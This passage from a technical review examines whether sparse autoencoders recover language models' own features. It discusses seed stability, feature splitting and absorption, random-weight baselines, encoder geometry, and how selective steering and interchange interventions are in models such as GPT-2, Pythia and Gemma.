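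Bhalla and colleagues' measurements support the first restriction much better than the second. Their templates hold the rest of the sentence nearly fixed, so the measurements show how many dimensions a concept needs but not whether other concepts use the same ones. Their theory describes an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own manifold, but they explicitly do not claim that real networks satisfy this. A proper test would vary tense, topic and day together and check whether an activation's position in the plane that represents the day depends on anything except the day.

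Llama-3.1-8B represents colours on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. If lightness runs up the axis of the bowl, the circle of hues widens or narrows as lightness changes, so changing the lightness also moves the activation within the plane of the hues. Colour as a whole may have its own subspace, but hue and lightness do not have separate ones. Whether this representation counts as separated therefore depends on whether one treats colour as a single factor or hue and lightness as two.

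### Concepts that depend on each other

Language has the same problem with lists of factors, on a larger scale. A text about a spaniel is also about a dog and about an animal. Changing the breed to "Siamese" would change the dog to a cat, and a text about tax law has no breed to change. The symmetry definition assumes that each basic change can be made whatever the values of the other factors. This works for an object's position and colour, but not for a hierarchy. Sparse codes can represent "breed" as a factor that exists only in some texts, but they cannot make "dog" and "spaniel" vary freely, because every spaniel is a dog.

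Ordinary correlation between concepts is a weaker argument against separate factors, because a model can still keep correlated concepts in separate directions. Correlation does make statistical independence a poor training target or test.

Dependence over time creates a further problem for the tools. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that mentions a Gryffindor scarf, round glasses, a scar and a wand before naming Harry Potter. The earlier words make the name predictable, and much of what the model represents at that token was already present at the previous ones.

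### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, using samples from the Pile, a large text collection. They compared the real activations with an artificial series designed to have the same statistics at every position.

First they took the activations at one position in many texts and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the cloud of activations. This dimension rose steadily with position in both models, while for the artificial series it stayed almost flat. They read this as a sign that later activations need more concepts to explain them. The inference is indirect, because later positions also follow a wider range of possible contexts. Activations could therefore vary more across texts without any one of them holding more concepts.

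Next they measured how strongly an activation correlates with those a few tokens earlier. These correlations changed with position, again unlike those in the artificial series. Finally, they measured how much of an activation's variance could be explained by a weighted sum of the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the sum explained up to 80%. Some of that is automatic, since 500 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12% of a random vector, but 80% is much higher.

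Standard SAEs are a poor match for this. Minimizing squared error plus a sparsity penalty λR(z) is equivalent to finding the most probable code z under a prior proportional to exp(−λR(z)), if the reconstruction errors are Gaussian with a suitable variance. Training adds up the loss over tokens, and adding penalties means multiplying priors:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

Under this prior, the concepts at one token give no information about those at the next, and the expected number of active concepts is the same at the start of a text as at the end. But data can override a prior, so an ordinary SAE can still activate the same feature at every token if a text stays on one subject. A TopK SAE is more strictly limited because it activates a fixed number of features at each token, which could cause errors if later activations do contain more concepts.

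These correlations also have little bearing on whether concepts are separate. A factor that keeps its value for a whole paragraph makes neighbouring activations similar even if it has its own direction. SlowVAE used this kind of persistence in video to separate the factors.

The remedy that Lubana and colleagues propose, the Temporal SAE, uses persistence too. It splits the code at each token into two parts:

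1. An attention layer uses the earlier activations to produce a predictable part of the code.
2. The method subtracts the reconstruction of that part from the current activation.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder finds a sparse code for the remainder, the novel part.
4. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the sum of the two.

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the method assumes that only the new information, not the whole activation, is independent over time. After training on activations from Gemma-2-2B for a billion tokens, it reconstructed activations on web text as well as a BatchTopK SAE did, with a normalized error of 0.139 for both. It did slightly better on simple stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly worse on computer code (0.152 against 0.149).

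Lubana and colleagues report that the Temporal SAE also separates slow-moving information from fast-moving information, finds the boundaries between events in a story, and correctly parses garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. They found that existing SAEs had significant trouble with all three tasks.

The predictable part made up between 74% and 81% of the activation's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65%. Much of what the attention layer predicts may therefore be an offset that hardly differs between texts and contains less of the subject matter than the name suggests. The predictable part also carries no sparsity penalty, so the objective does little to separate a text's lasting subject, tone and tense into different entries.

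## Whether sparse autoencoders find structure or impose it

The Temporal SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE can reconstruct activations equally well while dividing them differently, so reconstruction cannot show whether either division belongs to the language model. Researchers who think SAEs recover the model's own factors can make stronger predictions:

- Training an SAE again from a different random start should give the same features.
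- An SAE trained on a network with random weights should find much less, since that network has learned nothing.
- If an experimenter builds the factors into the data, the SAE should recover them.

If sparse autoencoders impose the structure, their features should change with arbitrary choices such as the random seed and the dictionary size, and should look convincing even when there is no structure to find.

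### Training the same autoencoder twice

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

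In their main test, two SAEs with 32,768 features each were trained on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They were given the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

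Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87). The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer, often foreign, words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not provide a list of the features the model truly uses. VAEs have a similar weakness, since the random seed accounted for much of the variation in disentanglement scores among Locatello and colleagues' 12,600 models.

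SAEs also need more data to agree on features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. Yet after 5 million, reconstruction was already nearly as good as the reference's, and single features could identify labelled concepts about as well. The reference is a single run, so the remaining gap may reflect both a shortage of data and the usual disagreement between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

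### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed reply. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features look more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, partly because the matching rule is looser and checks only decoder directions. The model, layer and dictionary size also differed.

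The unstable features contributed less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did much more harm to both. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

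The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace that was much the same in every run. An artificial example suggests why. The team generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many different sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane, so different runs find different sets. Nelson and colleagues' theorem about four directions in one plane predicts this ambiguity.

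This is a partial defence of SAEs. Where it applies, the model determines the subspace, and the random seed determines only the directions within it. The SAE may then have found real structure, if disentanglement is defined as giving each factor its own subspace, although its individual features are still arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. About 8% of features were still unstable even after ten billion tokens of training.

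The choice of SAE made a large difference, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty learned more of the same features across random seeds than TopK SAEs, which became popular because they reconstruct activations better.

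Several groups have tried to make features more consistent. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' review, some tie the dictionary directions to examples in the data, some train on text that the language model itself generated, and others put the features in a fixed order so that the early ones must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. But the method needs several training runs, and the final training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruction.

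SAEs trained with different seeds must agree if they are finding the model's own features, but agreement does not prove that they are. A strong enough prior will lead every run to the same answer, even a wrong one. This is a particular concern for the L1 penalty, the most stable option in the table, because it can favour the wrong dictionary.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. The activation for a red square is then the "red" direction plus the "square" direction, each at strength 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to explain why larger dictionaries can give worse features.

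| Dictionary | Entries | Code for a red square | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per colour and per shape | 6 | "red" at 1, "square" at 1 | 2 |
| One entry per coloured shape | 9 | "red square" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

As with tense and sentiment, the L1 penalty favours the second dictionary, although it contains no entry for red. Combined entries can lower the penalty even when the SAE lacks room for all nine. With seven entries, it can keep the basic six and add "red square". If the nine objects are equally common, this reduces the average penalty from 2 to 1.93, and the reduction is larger if red squares are more common than the rest. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but training similarly favours combined entries when k is small, because using one entry for two features leaves another of the k active entries free for a different feature.

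Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. To study it, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. When a feature had no close match in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction. For example, the smallest SAE had no counterpart to a feature for the phrase "make sure". When there was a close match, adding the feature usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Some of these overlapping features resembled several entries of the smaller dictionary at once, as a feature for "red square" would resemble entries for "red" and "square".

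Next they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 entries and combined about four of them to approximate each direction. It split the "Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 features, a language model read descriptions of the parts and picked the matching feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

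Leask and colleagues conclude that the features are not atomic and that no dictionary size is the correct one. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. The evidence against atomic features is suggestive but incomplete, because the meta-SAE's parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. GPT-2 could have a direction for Einstein that is more than the sum of general facts about him. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its parts may be as artificial as the features it breaks up. The evidence on dictionary size is stronger, since changing the size changes the features' level of detail, and the training loss doesn't indicate which level the model uses.

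Feature absorption, a related problem, arises when one concept implies another. For example, an SAE might have one entry for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, "begins with L" and "lion", so an accurate code uses both entries at strength 1. Training can lower the sparsity penalty by tilting the "lion" entry towards "begins with L" and weakening the general entry whenever the word is "lion".

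Let δ be the share of the general direction that the "lion" entry takes over. If dictionary directions have length 1, the total strength for "lion" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

This is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when it is 0.5, and 1.41 when it is 1. The encoder can make this change by subtracting δ times the "lion" signal from the input to the general entry, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. *A is for Absorption* (2024) similarly proves that, for a family of SAEs with two hierarchically related features, the sparsity loss always falls as absorption increases, provided the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

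With full absorption, the SAE has an apparently clear "begins with L" feature that doesn't activate on "lion". A linear probe on the activation would still detect the first letter, so the gap is in the SAE's dictionary, not the language model. This is a clear case of the method imposing a division. Absorption also shouldn't disappear with more data, since the training objective rewards it, and Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more activations did not consistently reduce it. But absorption probably doesn't explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption but makes the features from different runs more similar.

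### Networks that have learned nothing

Training SAEs on models with random weights directly tests whether good-looking features are evidence of anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the original token vectors in only some versions, and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. They also used the Pythia models as they were before their first training step.

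As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

The team scored each feature by how well an automatic description of it predicted whether marks in a text fell on tokens that activated the feature. The control scored near chance, while random models scored much closer to trained ones, especially at larger sizes. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from random and trained models about equally well by several measures.

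Trained and random models differed in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe, so it receives full marks on a description-based metric.

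The SAEs may have correctly described structure that was already in the text. Text is sparse, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands and most topics are absent from most passages. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a code with few active entries and the columns of D are directions. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code and new directions, so the random network preserves the text's structure and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues' SAE for Pythia-160M had 49,152 entries, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so it had room for roughly one feature per token.

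Nonlinear layers complicate this account. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that the networks also made their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the current version claims only that the usual scores can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones.

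Seed stability separates trained models from random ones better than automatic description scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the fraction of features that recurred across seeds collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. This is some of the best evidence that SAE features depend on what the model has learned. But the small dictionary may explain part of the collapse. It had 16,384 entries, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens. If the random model mainly preserves token identity, different runs may have grouped the tokens differently because there were too few entries to give each token its own.

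### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's directions random and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should clearly outscore both baselines.

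One test measured how well the best single feature could identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Another involved editing, in which an experimenter swaps some SAE features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" to change the country the model associates with the city without changing the language it associates with it. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
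|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The single-feature result is the most damaging. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a labelled concept by chance. The random-dictionary baseline isn't wholly random, though, because its encoder still learns when each feature should be active. The fully trained SAE was still clearly better on reconstruction and editing, so those tests do detect some learning.

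The paper's claim that random baselines match trained SAEs depends mostly on a third version, which lets each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine with its starting value stays above 0.8. This version explained 0.79 of the variance and scored 0.78 on editing, and its features were nearly as easy to describe as those of a fully trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90). But the limit still leaves plenty of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict against SAEs.

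### Data with known factors

Experimenters can directly measure how well an SAE recovers features when they choose the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

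They then made some features far more common than others, which is closer to real text. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. All the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, so you could tell almost nothing from reconstruction about which design had found the features.

This test was demanding because, by the rough rule from compressed sensing, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 101 dimensions, slightly more than were available. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to identify the dictionary, and the other designs' failure was not inevitable. In an easier artificial test, Heap and colleagues confirmed that SAEs with a well-chosen L1 penalty and enough entries could recover the true features almost perfectly.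 SAEs can therefore find real structure, but only with suitable settings, and nobody can check those settings against the true features of a real language model, which are unknown.

Random directions lack the grammar and hierarchy that make language difficult. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages: nested brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and a simple fragment of English. They knew the rules that generated each language, and the models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

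Without using labels, TopK SAEs found features that matched these rules. On the brackets, one feature activated when the nesting exceeded a certain depth. On the arithmetic expressions, one activated exactly when one more expression would complete the string. On English, the SAEs found features for each part of speech.

The results depended heavily on the training setup, though. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how often it still produced valid strings. On English, TopK SAEs averaged 92% with no normalization, 81% with normalized inputs, and 0.4% with both inputs and reconstructions normalized. SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged at most about 1% and consistently failed to find interpretable features. In most of these setups the dictionary directions could have any length, which undermines the L1 penalty, but L1 SAEs still did poorly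 when the lengths were fixed. L1 SAEs were the most stable in the GPT-2 experiments, so this is further evidence that an SAE can be stable without recovering the correct features.

The model may not have used even the good features. Menon and colleagues held the arithmetic feature at its largest value, at zero, or at the negative of its largest value, and let the model continue. If a string needed four more expressions, the model still produced four every time. Fixing the adjective feature also had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech. The features correlated with a real variable, but the model evidently did not depend on them, perhaps because it stored the same information elsewhere. The researchers then added a training term that rewards features for affecting the output, using tokens from the same sequence as weak supervision. This often produced interpretable features with causal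 effects, though they present it only as a proof of concept.

Board games offer a test case between random vectors and ordinary text, because the board state is known at every move. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. They suspect that language behaves differently because many useful concepts in text are rare words or topics, so sparsity in the input already lines up with meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, an SAE would find fewer easy features in a random chess model, making the benefit of training easier to see.

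### Each design assumes a geometry

SAE designs that fail on one test often succeed on another, and Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Projecting Assumptions*. The design of an SAE's encoder restricts the shape of the region of activation space in which each feature is active. A feature can match a concept exactly only if the activations with that concept fill a region whose shape the encoder allows.

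In a ReLU SAE, feature i is active when w_i·h + b_i is above zero, which means it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU raises the threshold but keeps the boundary flat. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others.

Suppose three concepts have activations at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Because the middle point lies halfway between the other two, any side that contains it also contains at least one of them, so no ReLU feature can respond to the middle concept alone.

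A TopK SAE can separate the three points. Suppose its dictionary directions are at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, its encoder uses the same directions, and k is 1, so only the entry with the largest dot product is active. At the middle point, (0.5, 0.5), the 45-degree entry is active because its dot product is 0.71 and the others' are 0.5. At (1, 0), the 0-degree entry is active, with a dot product of 1 against 0.71 for the 45-degree entry. Because only one entry can be active at a time, each responds to its own wedge of the plane.

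TopK has a different limitation, which is that k is the same for every activation even when concepts need different numbers of entries. If one concept varies along a single direction and another varies in three dimensions, setting k to 1 loses most of the second, while setting it to 3 makes the SAE use unnecessary entries for the first. ReLU and JumpReLU suit this case better because they can vary the number of active features. A language model may contain both kinds of difficulty, as with the circle of weekdays alongside concepts that need only one direction.

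Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result, since in both cases a method succeeds only if its assumptions match the data. They designed an SAE, SpaDE, for concepts that differ in dimension and can't be separated by a flat boundary, and report that it found concepts that the standard designs missed. Choosing a suitable design still requires knowing something about how the model arranges its concepts, which is what researchers hoped to learn from the SAE.

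## Whether separate features give separate control

Even if an SAE found a feature that responded only to tense, and found it again in every training run, changing that feature might alter more than the tense. Reading a concept from an activation and changing it require different vectors unless the concept directions are perpendicular.

Suppose an activation is t·a + s·b, where t and s are tense and sentiment as before, a is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights u = (1, −0.75) returns t exactly, because its dot product is 1 with a and 0 with b. Weights of (0, 1.25) return s in the same way. Adding 2a to the activation of a positive present-tense sentence raises the tense reading from −1 (present) to 1 (past) and leaves the sentiment reading at 1. Adding 1.28u instead also raises the tense reading to 1, but it lowers the sentiment reading to −0.2, so u is a bad direction for steering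 tense even though it measures tense exactly.

An SAE reads a feature with its encoder weights, but steering adds a different vector, the feature's decoder direction. MCC and DCI score only the encoder's output, so they don't test the decoder direction or whether later layers respond to it. For example, Menon and colleagues' arithmetic feature tracked a real variable but did not control the output.

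### Changing a city's country but not its continent

An early benchmark for this problem is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark relies on interchange interventions, swaps like the one Korznikov and colleagues used to edit "Paris". To test a feature that supposedly stores a city's continent, the steps are:

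1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and substitute the recorded value. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same substitution for "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts in step 2 that change as intended. The Iso score is the share in step 3 that stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. A substitution that does nothing scores about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, while one that replaces the whole state scores about 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, so both get a Disentangle score of about 0.5.

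A version of distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best on the language model Llama2-7B. DAS learns a rotation of activation space so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others alone. It trains on the same behaviour that the benchmark measures, so it should beat unsupervised methods. Still, Huang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the useful features are directions spread over many neurons.

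In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the city test to four public SAEs. They kept the 40 cities that were single tokens and whose country and continent GPT-2 knew. For each SAE, they trained a mask to choose which features to swap. The table gives the Disentangle scores for changing the country while keeping the continent.

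| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 94% |
| Single neurons | 71% | 73% |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73% | 70% |
| Bloom SAE (standard ReLU) | 43% | 64% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs | 54% | 44% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs and later layers | 59% | 44% |

Only the TopK SAE did about as well as single neurons, and the neurons themselves showed little separation between country and continent. At layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons when the task was to change the country, but only 12% when it was to change the continent. In both tasks the country came out right about 97% of the time and the continent less than half the time. Swapping nearly all the neurons changes the continent along with the country, and swapping very few changes neither, so the continent is probably right mainly when the two cities share one. The TopK SAE's results follow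 the same pattern, so a score near 70% here is weak evidence of separation.

The lowest scores are partly due to poor reconstruction. At layer 1, replacing the activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction cut GPT-2's accuracy on these facts to about half, even before any swap.

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS scores that GPT-2 stores country and continent in separate subspaces, which an SAE could in principle have found. But the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, and many different rotations could fit 40 points in a 768-dimensional space. A test on new cities, which RAVEL provides, would be stronger evidence.

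### Steering one concept and watching the others

Mueller and colleagues compared features' correlational scores with the results of steering those same features. The sentences they generated cover eleven concept values: active or passive voice, past or present tense, three sentiments and four domains (news, science, fantasy and other). They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often to see whether an SAE would merge them. They trained ReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders on a middle layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) on the last layer. SSAEs learn from differences between the activations of two texts.

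The SAEs scored high on the disentanglement and informativeness parts of DCI but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many features. When probes could use only a limited number of features, their performance generally levelled off at about ten, but with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. The supervised probes had clearly higher MCCs than any SAE until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

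These scores led the team to expect selective steering. They thought that if steering failed, it would be because a single feature was too weak to change its own concept, not because it also changed others. To test this, they found the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its maximum strength in the training data. They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors could not cause the effects. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

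The selectivity score is the size of the change in the target divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other concepts. A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. The table shows average scores when the correlation between positive sentiment and science was only 0.1, with the best single score in brackets.

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
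|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

Steering raised the target concept, but it also moved many unrelated ones. A second score, independence, compares a concept's response to its own feature with its responses to the features of other concepts. Its averages were also low, between 0.24 and 0.60. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 had no consistent effect on selectivity. For TopK SAEs, selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

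The scores understate how selective the features are, because the denominator covers seven to nine values. With eight values, a feature that moved them all equally would score 0.125. A score of 0.25 means that side effects average half the size of the intended effect, and 0.84 means that they average about 15% of it. A shift in voice also counts twice, as a rise for active and a fall for passive. The TopK features in Pythia were therefore fairly selective, but the ReLU features were poor even after allowing for these effects.

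### Effects that add without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features are disjoint, their term for features that don't interfere with each other. They steered two features separately, added up the effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every SAE type, model and concept they reported.

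These invented changes in log-odds show how effects can add exactly and still spread across concepts.

| Steered feature | Past tense | Positive sentiment | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Past tense" | +2 | +1.5 | −1 |
| "Positive sentiment" | +0.5 | +3 | +2 |
| Both | +2.5 | +4.5 | +1 |

The last row is the exact sum of the other two, so the two features don't interact. But with only these three values, the tense feature has a selectivity of 2/(1.5 + 1) = 0.8, because it also changes sentiment and topic. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing two features don't interact is not enough to show that each controls only one concept.

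Additivity could still be useful because, if effects also grow in proportion to steering strength, combining features can cancel a side effect. Steering the tense feature at full strength and the sentiment feature at minus half strength would change past tense by 1.75 and sentiment by 0. It would also change science by −2, and cancelling that would take a third feature. This method treats the features as a mixed code like code B and unmixes them with a matrix. It requires a list of the concepts that matter and a measurement of every feature's effect on each one. The team did not test such combinations.

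The experimental setup also helps explain the near-perfect R². For SSAEs, both the steering and the probe act on the last layer, with almost no nonlinear computation between them, so the effects are almost bound to add. For the other SAEs, the predicted and actual changes both include the large effect of the target's own feature. An interaction could be too small compared with that effect to lower R² much, but still be large compared with the side effects.

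### Whether the side effects are real

Mueller and colleagues measured the results with probes rather than human readers. They had confirmed that the probes were specific to their concepts, but only on ordinary activations. Setting a feature to five times its maximum can push an activation far outside the ordinary range, where a probe may respond to directions that never varied in its training data. They also looked at some generated text. After "Once upon a time," Gemma's unsteered continuation described a box of pencils, while steering the science feature produced a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. Steering can therefore affect the text as intended, but a few samples aren't enough to tell how often the side effects appear in it.

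Strong steering alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. If effects grow in proportion to steering strength, weaker steering reduces the intended effect and the side effects by the same factor, so selectivity stays the same. The additivity results make roughly proportional effects plausible, but the published selectivity scores were measured at only one strength.

A more basic objection is that some side effects may be correct inferences. Scientific prose tends to be more neutral than fantasy, so a model that predicts a science text can correctly change its sentiment prediction too, even if it stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions. The generated sentences did not have this dependence at low correlation, but Pythia and Gemma had learned from ordinary text, which does have it. RAVEL's country test is even more demanding, since a model scores higher if it places Paris in Japan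 but still in Europe. Selective outputs are therefore good evidence of separate control, but when outputs are unselective, the features may be mixed or later layers may have connected concepts that do depend on each other.

The experiment's small scale adds to the uncertainty, since it covers four categorical concepts in sentences generated from a grammar. The team wanted to find conditions under which steering fails, not to estimate how often it fails in practice. Still, one failure under such favourable conditions shows that a high DCI score doesn't guarantee selective control.

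### Features that detect and features that control

The experiment may have steered the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that distinguished two kinds of feature. Input features mainly respond to patterns in the text, while output features have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Very few features were both. For instance, a feature that activates on the word "Paris" need not make the model more likely to write "Paris". Choosing features by how well they correlate with a concept in the input favours input features.

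Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the steering with features chosen by gradient attribution. This method estimates how much each feature contributes to a probe's output by multiplying the feature's strength by the output's sensitivity to it. These output features had much larger effects but were slightly less selective, which makes sense because the method selects for a large effect on the target and ignores effects on everything else.

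A feature's effect can also depend on the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always subtracts its decoder direction, so the first change to the activation differs between contexts only in size. Later layers process that change together with the rest of the context. If the feature worked as a simple control, the resulting changes in token scores would also share a direction.

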